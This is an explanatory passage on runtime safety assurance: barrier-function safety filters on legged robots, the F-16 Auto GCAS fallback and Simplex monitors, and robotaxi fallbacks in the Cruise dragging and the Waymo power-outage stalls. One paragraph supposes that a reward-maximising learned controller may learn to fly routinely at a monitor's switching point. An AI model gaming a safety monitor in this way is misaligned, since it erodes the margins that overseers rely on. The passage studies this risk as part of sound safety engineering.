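*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also does not assume a particular kind of noise. It builds the barrier function from flat pieces, which can fit complicated safe regions while keeping the computation manageable.

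### Tests on walking and driving robots

Mestres and colleagues then tried their filter on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It had to walk a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, over a sideways-sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. They recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbances. Without a filter, the slope pushed the robot out of the safe region, and an ordinary filter that ignored the noise did not prevent this. The version based on averaged samples kept the robot safe in four of five runs. It clearly helped, but with only five runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

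*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applied Freedman's inequality to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It is a safety filter that adjusts only the velocity commands sent to the robot's walking controller, so an engineer can add it to a controller whose workings are unknown. The team recorded about six minutes of walking for each of two controllers and trained a neural network to predict the difference between commanded and actual movement. The operator chooses an acceptable risk for a short run of steps, and the system uses Freedman's bound to calculate the α that achieves it. It recalculates α for each new run, so the total risk is at most the sum of the risks of the separate runs.

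Without a filter, the robot touched obstacles while following its planned path. With an ordinary filter, it either collided or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long to arrive. With the new filter, it passed the obstacles without touching them. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot straight at people, and the new filter kept it clear of them.

The proof of the filter's concavity condition covers only one obstacle, and the variance limit comes from recorded data, so the guarantee is weaker in a crowd or on terrain unlike the training terrain. The simulations measured the share of time steps in which the robot was unsafe, not the share of runs in which it failed, so a violation rate below the target does not directly confirm the bound.

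Filters with learned barrier functions did well in several tests in 2026. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot walked between waypoints while a small drone randomly turned towards it. During training, the simulated drone had flown only in straight lines. The paper's filter was the safest of the methods tested and made the most progress. In one encounter, a drone turned into the robot's path, and a filter based on worst-case analysis let them collide, while the paper's filter avoided a collision.

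A filter designed only for safety can also stop a robot from doing its task, as with the drone that never takes off. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a Go2 robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, the robot rarely completed the jump with a filter designed only to avoid failure. With a filter also designed to get it to the far side, it often crossed but was likely to fall on landing. The successful filter changed the walking commands so that the robot could cross, land and stay upright afterwards, which the real robot also did.

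*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a delivery robot on ten obstacle layouts. The best planner without a filter completed seven. Another planner completed at most four on its own, but all ten when either of two learned filters corrected its commands 200 times a second. The filters were trained only on synthetic warehouse data. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

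On that robot, the barrier value sometimes dropped slightly below zero, perhaps because of measurement noise or model errors. The invariance guarantee does not apply then, because the robot is already outside the set the filter is meant to keep it in. The robot still avoided a collision because the designers had drawn the obstacles larger than they were and the filter quickly steered it back.

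## A fallback manoeuvre that takes over: automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

Unlike the safety filters in the previous section, a fallback controller leaves the main controller alone until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, works this way in US fighter jets such as the F-16. The main controller is a human pilot, and the safety property is that the aircraft does not hit the ground.

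In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

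In the 1990s the US Air Force was losing four or five aircraft a year because pilots flew working jets into the ground. Before Auto GCAS, it had tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

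### Predicting the recovery

While the jet flies, its computer repeatedly works out what would happen if a recovery began now. Skoog (2009), who managed the tests for NASA, sets out the steps in the briefing *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*:

1. The computer finds the aircraft's position and reads the ground heights around its expected path from a stored digital map.
2. It divides this area into distance bands and keeps only the highest point in each. A peak slightly to one side therefore counts as if it were straight ahead.
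3. It simulates the recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and a climb. The simulation allows for the jet's weight, configuration and available thrust.
4. It adds margins for error and compares the predicted path with the terrain profile.
5. If the path meets the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the terrain.

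The system therefore maintains the safety invariant that a recovery that clears the terrain is still available. The pilot can do anything that keeps this true. This is the same idea as the drone's stopping distance, with a pull-up instead of braking.

Height above the ground is a poor measure of how close a jet is to losing its last chance to recover. Test teams instead use the available reaction time, which is how long the pilot can wait before it is too late to avoid the ground. For example, a jet flying at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) might need one second to roll level before pulling up at roughly 5 g, along an arc with a radius of about a kilometre.

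| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull-up | Reaction time left at 700 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m | 15 m | 19 s |
| 30° | 100 m | 137 m | 4.6 s |
| 60° | 173 m | 510 m | 0.1 s |

A system that always took over at 700 metres would interrupt the shallow dive 19 seconds too early and barely save the steep one.

In 1995, researchers studied when a takeover would annoy pilots. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds of reaction time left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Burns says her team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

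### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture. A main controller, which need not be proved safe, normally controls the system. A simple fallback controller can keep the system safe from any state in a known region. A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave that region, and if it is, a switch gives control to the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues classify this design as runtime assurance, a broader term for components that check an unproven controller's commands while the system runs and override unsafe ones. Shields and safety filters are also forms of runtime assurance.

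The main advantage is that engineers only have to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch, so they can replace or update the main controller without repeating the safety proof. The fallback can also be crude because it doesn't have to complete the mission. The F-16 system uses a single recovery manoeuvre that its designers checked in advance, instead of calculating the best escape for each situation. Hobbs and colleagues add that pilots trusted the manoeuvre partly because they had been trained to fly the same one.

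### Computing the safe region in advance or checking it in flight

The monitor needs a way to determine whether the fallback would still work from a given state. Before the system runs, engineers can compute and store the region of states where it works, as with the drone's formula for stopping distance, so that the monitor only has to check whether a state lies inside. This is much harder for a jet, because a table with twenty values for each of ten state variables would need about ten trillion entries and would be valid for only one piece of terrain.

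The alternative is to simulate the fallback from a given state, which avoids having to write the region down. If the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere the system can remain safe indefinitely, the state belongs to the region. For the drone, a safe end is a hover outside the closed zone. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so designers may use a circular holding pattern instead. In Auto GCAS, the final climb serves a similar purpose, provided that no higher ground lies beyond the area the computer scanned.

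The monitor must check the state that the next command would lead to, not only the present one. Suppose the drone is 20 metres from the closed zone at 12 metres per second, chooses a command every half second and needs 18 metres to stop. It is safe now, but if it flies on for another half second, it will be 14 metres away and unable to stop in time. A monitor that checked only the present state would allow this.

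If the check is in the right place, the proof is a short induction. Let *S* be the set of states from which the fallback's path is safe and ends in a safe resting region.

1. The system starts in *S*.
2. If the main controller's command leads to a state in *S*, the switch allows it, so the system stays in *S*.
3. Otherwise the switch applies the fallback's command. The present state is in *S*, so the fallback's path from it is safe. After one step along that path, the rest is still safe and still ends in the resting region. The new state is therefore also in *S*.

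The proof doesn't depend on any property of the main controller, but it assumes that the simulation is exact and that the fallback behaves as simulated. In practice, longer predictions are usually less accurate. The computer also checks the simulated path only at separate points, so it could miss a brief violation between them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest spacing the points more closely or tightening the constraint to cover the gaps.

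### Margins instead of probabilities

Auto GCAS covers errors with margins, whereas the planners and shields in earlier sections assign probabilities to them. The test programme measured three sources of error: the navigation system's estimate of the jet's position, the heights in the terrain map and how precisely the autopilot flies the recovery.

If these errors can reach 10, 15 and 20 metres, a designer who knows only these limits has to add them, which gives a margin of 45 metres. At 200 metres per second in a 10° dive, the jet loses 35 metres of height each second, so the margin brings the takeover forward by 1.3 seconds, most of the 1.5 seconds that pilots accept. In a 60° dive, the same margin brings it forward by only a quarter of a second. A fixed margin therefore interferes most in shallow flight close to the ground, where ground-attack pilots often have to work.

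If the designer also knew that the errors were independent and rarely large, a margin of about 27 metres, the square root of the sum of their squares, might be enough. The takeover would then come only 0.8 seconds early. Using margins alone makes the takeover earlier than that, but the designer does not have to estimate how likely each error is, or how likely a pilot is to pull up unaided. It also needs little computing power, which matters on an old aircraft.

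An operator cannot tell from a margin such as 45 metres whether the recovery fails once in a thousand dives or once in a million, and so cannot compare the risk with the limit on a chance constraint. The pilot still trades risk against interference by choosing a mode. The "norm" mode has margins for most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks them for very low flight and gives less protection.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, in which the monitor simulates a path for each disturbance within known bounds and switches if any path becomes unsafe. This replaces separate margins with a model of how the errors grow, but it still gives no probabilities.

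### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system can prevent collisions only if pilots leave it on, which helps explain why its main purpose ranks last. During development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary takeover would probably make pilots turn it off.

"Do no harm" mostly concerns faulty information. If the navigation system failed and gave the wrong attitude, the autopilot could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The computer therefore checks its inputs and does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and at extreme angles to the airflow, where the manoeuvre could cause a loss of control. "Do not interfere" rules out takeovers during landing. The pilot can interrupt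 a recovery or turn the system off.

The system does not enforce the invariant in these exceptions, so a recovery may no longer be available. The designers accepted this because they judged a wrong takeover to be worse than no takeover.

Test crews started with at least four seconds of reaction time, then worked down through three and two seconds to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. The last flight of this phase tested low flying over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. A Lockheed engineer on board said the jet was kicking up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). In all, the jet made 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, as Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article. If real emergencies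 resembled the tests, this record would rule out failure rates above about 0.2%.

Nuisance interventions are difficult to avoid in light aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version tuned for small planes. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations, but when they ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 ordinary flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily on over 30% of them. Most of these unnecessary takeovers were near airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, for instance when they touch down and take off again or practise emergency landings.

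In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report few nuisances with NASA's software. Their test covered only 53 flights, so it is weaker evidence about everyday flying. They also found that having several escape paths to choose from may let a light aircraft use a much gentler pull than engineers had expected. This could matter because ordinary autopilots usually stay below 2 g, and a gentle pull-up has to start earlier.

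Another approach replaces the sudden switch with the barrier functions from the previous section. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) adjust how quickly the barrier tightens according to the jet's flight conditions. They argue that research on ground collision avoidance has paid too little attention to nuisances.

### How many pilots it has saved

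The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its newer F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, a count that probably dates from around 2022. The laboratory's earlier article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

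Counting an activation as a save means claiming that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. The claim is strong when the pilot was unconscious, because the system acts only when almost no time is left. Two F-16 pilots blacked out over Nevada in 2020 and came round during the automatic pull-up. They helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science for *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* that their own actions would have come too late. A blackout alone does not prove that a pilot would have died. The Safety Center recorded eight blackouts across several types of aircraft that fiscal year, and all eight pilots survived, although Auto GCAS activated in only two of the cases.

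The claim that the system saved the jet is weaker when the pilot was awake. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center counts three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet himself. The F-22 uses a simpler version of the system, with a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain scan, leaving less data for reconstructing what would have happened without it.

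Even if every save is genuine, calculating the reduction in risk requires the number of ground collisions per flying hour in jets with the system and in similar jets without it. An earlier accident study, which had helped to halt the system's development, also lacked flying hours. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the study and added them. He could then show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

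A comparison group existed for some years because older F-16s had analogue flight computers that could not run the software. Two pilots died in F-16s without the system in late 2014, while it was saving its first pilots in other jets. But Guard and Reserve units flew many of the older jets, and their missions and experience may have differed, so simply comparing crash rates could mislead.

The count also omits any crash the system failed to prevent or helped to cause, and any tendency of pilots to fly lower because they trust it. In 2016 the Air Force used past accident rates to forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, but the official count had passed 10 by July 2020. Either the forecast was too low or some of these pilots would have survived anyway, and the count alone doesn't show which. The cases of unconscious pilots do show that the system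 works in real emergencies as well as in planned tests.

### What the manoeuvre does not cover

Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and a sudden pull-up by Auto GCAS could cause one. The laboratory therefore developed a system to prevent mid-air collisions, which chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft. A version combining both systems passed its flight tests in 2017 but lacked a data link suitable for operational use.

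If a second fallback is added, the two can require incompatible actions. A combined system can look for one manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and another jet, but it is more expensive to build. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify, but a switch has to rank them. If the switch ranks ground avoidance first, the aircraft may fly into a closed zone.

Taiwan lost an F-16V on a training flight in January 2026, before it had fitted Auto GCAS to its fleet. It expects to finish installing the system before the end of 2028, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, since it relies on the jet's own computers to fly the recovery.

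### Dropping the need for a trusted fallback

A standard Simplex design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe. This is feasible for a single pull-up, but much harder for a group of aircraft that must avoid one another. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans instead of the fallback itself. At each step:

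1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. An unproven backup planner proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe by repeating the last command.
3. A decision module, which engineers do have to verify, checks the whole sequence against a model of the system.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
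5. The system carries out the first command in the stored sequence and removes it from the store.

Suppose the drone is 40 metres from the closed zone, flying at 12 metres per second and making one decision a second. The planner proposes flying on for a second and then braking to a hover, which takes 12 + 18 = 30 metres, so the module accepts and stores the plan. One second later the drone is 28 metres away. The same proposal still needs 30 metres, so the module rejects it. The next step of the stored plan is to brake, and the drone stops 10 metres from the zone. It would have stopped in the same place if the planner had crashed or proposed full speed ahead at that point.

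The proof is again by induction. The system must start with a safe stored sequence. At each step, the module either replaces that sequence with a new one that has passed the check or continues with the rest of the old one, which is still safe. The drone therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the two unproven components produce.

A poor backup planner reduces performance but not safety, because the module overrides the main controller whenever the planner fails to find a safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the main controller always keeps control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan and the module accepts every safe one. Few real planners always find a safe plan when one exists. The safety proof still depends on the model. When motion is uncertain, the module has to check every state that disturbances could produce, and it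 may not finish in time.

The design was tested on simulated F-16s that used neural networks to avoid one another. When 15 aircraft flew across a circle towards the opposite side, two collided when only the networks were in control. With the decision module added, all 15 crossed in a pattern like a roundabout, keeping 1,500 feet apart.

### When a learned controller flies the jet

Since the Simplex proof assumes nothing about the main controller, a neural network can take the pilot's place. The US Air Force is moving towards such aircraft. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that AI agents can fly the modified F-16s. *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (AIAA, 2026) describes test pilots using AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. Both programmes put pilots on board, so a person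 can serve as one of the fallbacks.

NASA's software for light aircraft, which Hook and colleagues tested, is also a runtime assurance framework. Its designers intended it to follow ASTM F3269, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex functions that engineers cannot fully verify. The standard may let developers certify a learned controller by verifying the simpler parts around it.

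However, the evidence from human pilots may not carry over to a neural network. The 1.5-second rule is based on when people become uncomfortable, which a network does not. Most pilots come close to the switching point only by accident, but an agent that maximises reward may learn to fly there regularly if the best routes are low. It would rely on the terrain map, the navigation system and the recovery model far more often than a pilot does, so an error too rare to appear among a dozen saves could become a frequent cause of failure.

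## When stopping is not safe: robotaxi fallbacks

A fighter jet's fallback has to keep it flying, but a car can stop. When a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) develops a fault or cannot interpret a situation, it pulls over or stops where it is. Two incidents in San Francisco show how this can fail. In 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured woman along the road while pulling over. In 2025, robotaxis that had stopped during a power cut held up an ambulance and fire crews.

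### The minimal risk condition

A robotaxi's fallback is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be the lowest available, and the standard disclaims any safety purpose.

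Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran one of the San Francisco services, defined five degraded states for its cars, ranked by severity. In the mildest, the car finishes its shift and then goes in for service. In the third, it pulls over, parks and switches on its hazard lights. In the fourth, it slows gradually while steering out of risky places such as intersections. In the fifth, it has lost its main driving functions and stops quickly in its lane. These pullovers and stops serve the same purpose as the fallback controller in the Simplex architecture.

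Every fallback needs a safe resting state, and for a car that state is standing still. Stopping is usually safe for the passengers, but it can endanger people under the car, behind it or waiting for an ambulance it is blocking.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

Cruise (2024) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, two reports on the 2023 collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise paid for both reports, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports put the company in the best possible light.

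At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
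| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put it in a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

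In the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent's summary concludes that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman disagrees, based on figures in the body of the same report, which indicate that braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have prevented contact. By a rough calculation, a car braking at 0.8 g from 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop. That leaves only about 7 feet, or a quarter of a second, for the software to react and the brakes to engage.

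The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and chose its response accordingly. It treated anything other than a vehicle as a person, so losing track of the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. But it needed her position, and the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it chose to pull over into the outermost lane.

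The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would have stayed still if either its assessment of the impact or its map had been correct.

### The condition that stayed true

Cruise's monitors looked for malfunctions, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The degraded states measure how well a car can still reach a minimal risk condition. For the first four seconds of the dragging, the car could still steer, brake and pull over, so the condition that the monitors checked was true while the car was injuring someone.

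It became false only because the pedestrian's legs were making a wheel slip. The car detected that its wheel speeds no longer matched and entered a degraded state that made it stop. This check was not designed to detect people. According to Koopman, the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Checking whether any tracked person was touching the car would not have helped either. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby person is, including anyone who could be underneath. That condition depends on what the system knows, and the car would not have met it, because a pedestrian had vanished from its tracking a moment before it hit something.

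Weighing the penalties for each outcome, as ACAS X does, leads to the same conclusion. If blocking a lane for a minute has a penalty of 1 and driving with a person underneath has a penalty of 10,000, moving at once is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. No sensible estimate is that low just after a car has run over an unidentified object. Waiting would also have brought new information, because remote assistants in Arizona had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact. Instead, the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

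Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company's designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly. The reports do not confirm this, but there is a real trade-off, because a rule that keeps a car still after a collision also makes it an obstacle.

### The recall and the regulators

Cruise chose to keep the car still by updating the software that detects collisions. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers all 950 units of its driverless software, states that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five a year.

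The regulators' actions mostly concerned what Cruise had told them. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff did not mention it in their meetings with state and federal road regulators. They relied on playing a video, but connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

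The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury. The car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had cars on the road.

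### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped with their hazard lights blinking, including in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

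Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, however, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

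Such a queue can build up quickly. Suppose ten assistants each take a minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If twelve requests arrive each minute, 20% more than the assistants can handle, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant, so a car that would have paused for seconds can block an intersection for minutes.

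Asking for help and waiting is a cautious choice for a single car, but the fleet shares one group of assistants, and the power cut made many cars ask at once. An engineer who assumed that cars need help independently of one another would have badly underestimated the chance of a long wait. The same mistake is possible with the per-step risks in the first section that share a single cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

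Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total still shows how often a robotaxi stood still for at least two minutes in streets that were already jammed.

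In its account of a March 2026 public hearing, the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area.

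Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the hearing. Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to tell the city's supervisors how many it had for each car on the road.

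Each waiting car satisfied the property "no collision", so a monitor that checked only this would have reported nothing wrong. The harm came from where the cars stood and how long they stayed. Like the freezing robot in a crowd, they were cautious but remained in the way.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its service was new and its fleet smaller. It has now added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there the reason the signals are dark and reduces their requests for help.

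This shortens the queue but removes a check. Suppose an assistant prevents one dangerous crossing in every 10,000. On a day when the fleet crosses 7,000 dark signals, never asking an assistant would lead to 0.7 more dangerous crossings on average than asking every time. Whether that is worth fewer blocked streets depends on how often assistants overrule the cars, which Waymo did not report in either of its two accounts of the power cut.

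Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue requiring new rules. But in 2026 San Diego's public transport operator cited the power cut in a protest against Waymo's plan to expand in California, warning that stopped cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. Commission staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but ruled the protest outside the scope of their review because the DMV decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

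Cities in California have no such power over robotaxis, but a state law lets emergency services mark off an area that the cars must avoid. The software would then have one more condition to meet, "stay out of the marked area", which protects people outside the car. This helps only if the car receives the message and can still move.

### Checking whether the rest of the mission is still possible

Forbidden areas are part of a wider problem. A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still leave the vehicle unable to do what it must do later. Suppose a robotaxi with enough charge for 10 kilometres must collect a passenger 4 kilometres away and then drive 5 kilometres to a depot. A 2-kilometre detour at the start endangers nobody, but it lengthens the trip to 11 kilometres, so the car will run out of charge on the road.

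Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor for such cases. It receives the mission as a list of checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor works as follows:

1. It predicts the car's position and its progress through the mission for the next few steps.
2. At each step it checks driving safety, which means the distance to other vehicles, the time to a possible collision and the margin to the road's edge.
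3. It also checks whether the car can still reach the remaining checkpoints and the goal within the budget, without entering a restricted area.
4. If any predicted step fails either check, it replaces the command with a fallback that keeps to the lane and slows down.

The researchers ran the tests in a simple highway simulator. They injected faults into the high-level commands, which made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste its budget. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

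| Method | Missions completed | Restricted-area violations | Average number of fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, predicted ahead | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety and mission, predicted ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

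The monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults because they had no information about the mission. The present-state monitor included the mission rules and intervened 30 times per run, but it completed no more missions than having no monitor, because it often intervened too late. The new method completed just over half of its missions when it predicted one or two steps ahead, and 72–73% when it predicted four or more.

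In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for highway driving issued the commands. It completed 28% of its missions alone and 75% with the new monitor.

The remaining failures are the most relevant to robotaxis. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs, and the monitor had activated the fallback in all of them. In 24, the car broke a driving-safety limit. Detecting the problem was usually not enough, because slowing down in dense traffic did not always bring the car to a safe state. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the method needs stronger ways to recover and replan.

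The monitor also wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rates came from very few runs, apparently six per setting, so they don't show which setting is best.

The mission in this paper also covers only the vehicle's own goals. A car waiting at a dark signal still has its checkpoints, goal and most of its budget, so the monitor could allow the wait until the budget ran low. To keep the car from blocking an ambulance, a designer would have to include the needs of other road users in the mission, for instance by limiting how long a car may stand in a traffic lane. The car would then need a safe way to leave the lane without a remote assistant.

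### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Two bad incidents do not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian first, without braking, and fled. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo's government relations director for California said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers.

The Voice of San Francisco's account of the hearing gives neither the mileage nor the method behind this figure. This kind of calculation divides crashes by miles driven and compares the result with a rate for human drivers. The human rate has to count the same kinds of crash and come from similar streets, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city centres. Serious-injury crashes are a good choice because police records miss many minor crashes but few severe ones.

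Serious crashes are also rare, which makes the percentage uncertain. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 over the same distance and Waymo had 3, a reduction of 88%. Chance could produce 3 crashes if the true average were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be as small as 65%, which would still be a large improvement, or as large as 98%.

The evidence on deaths is necessarily weaker. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two over that distance. Even zero deaths would be consistent with a rate more than twice the human one.

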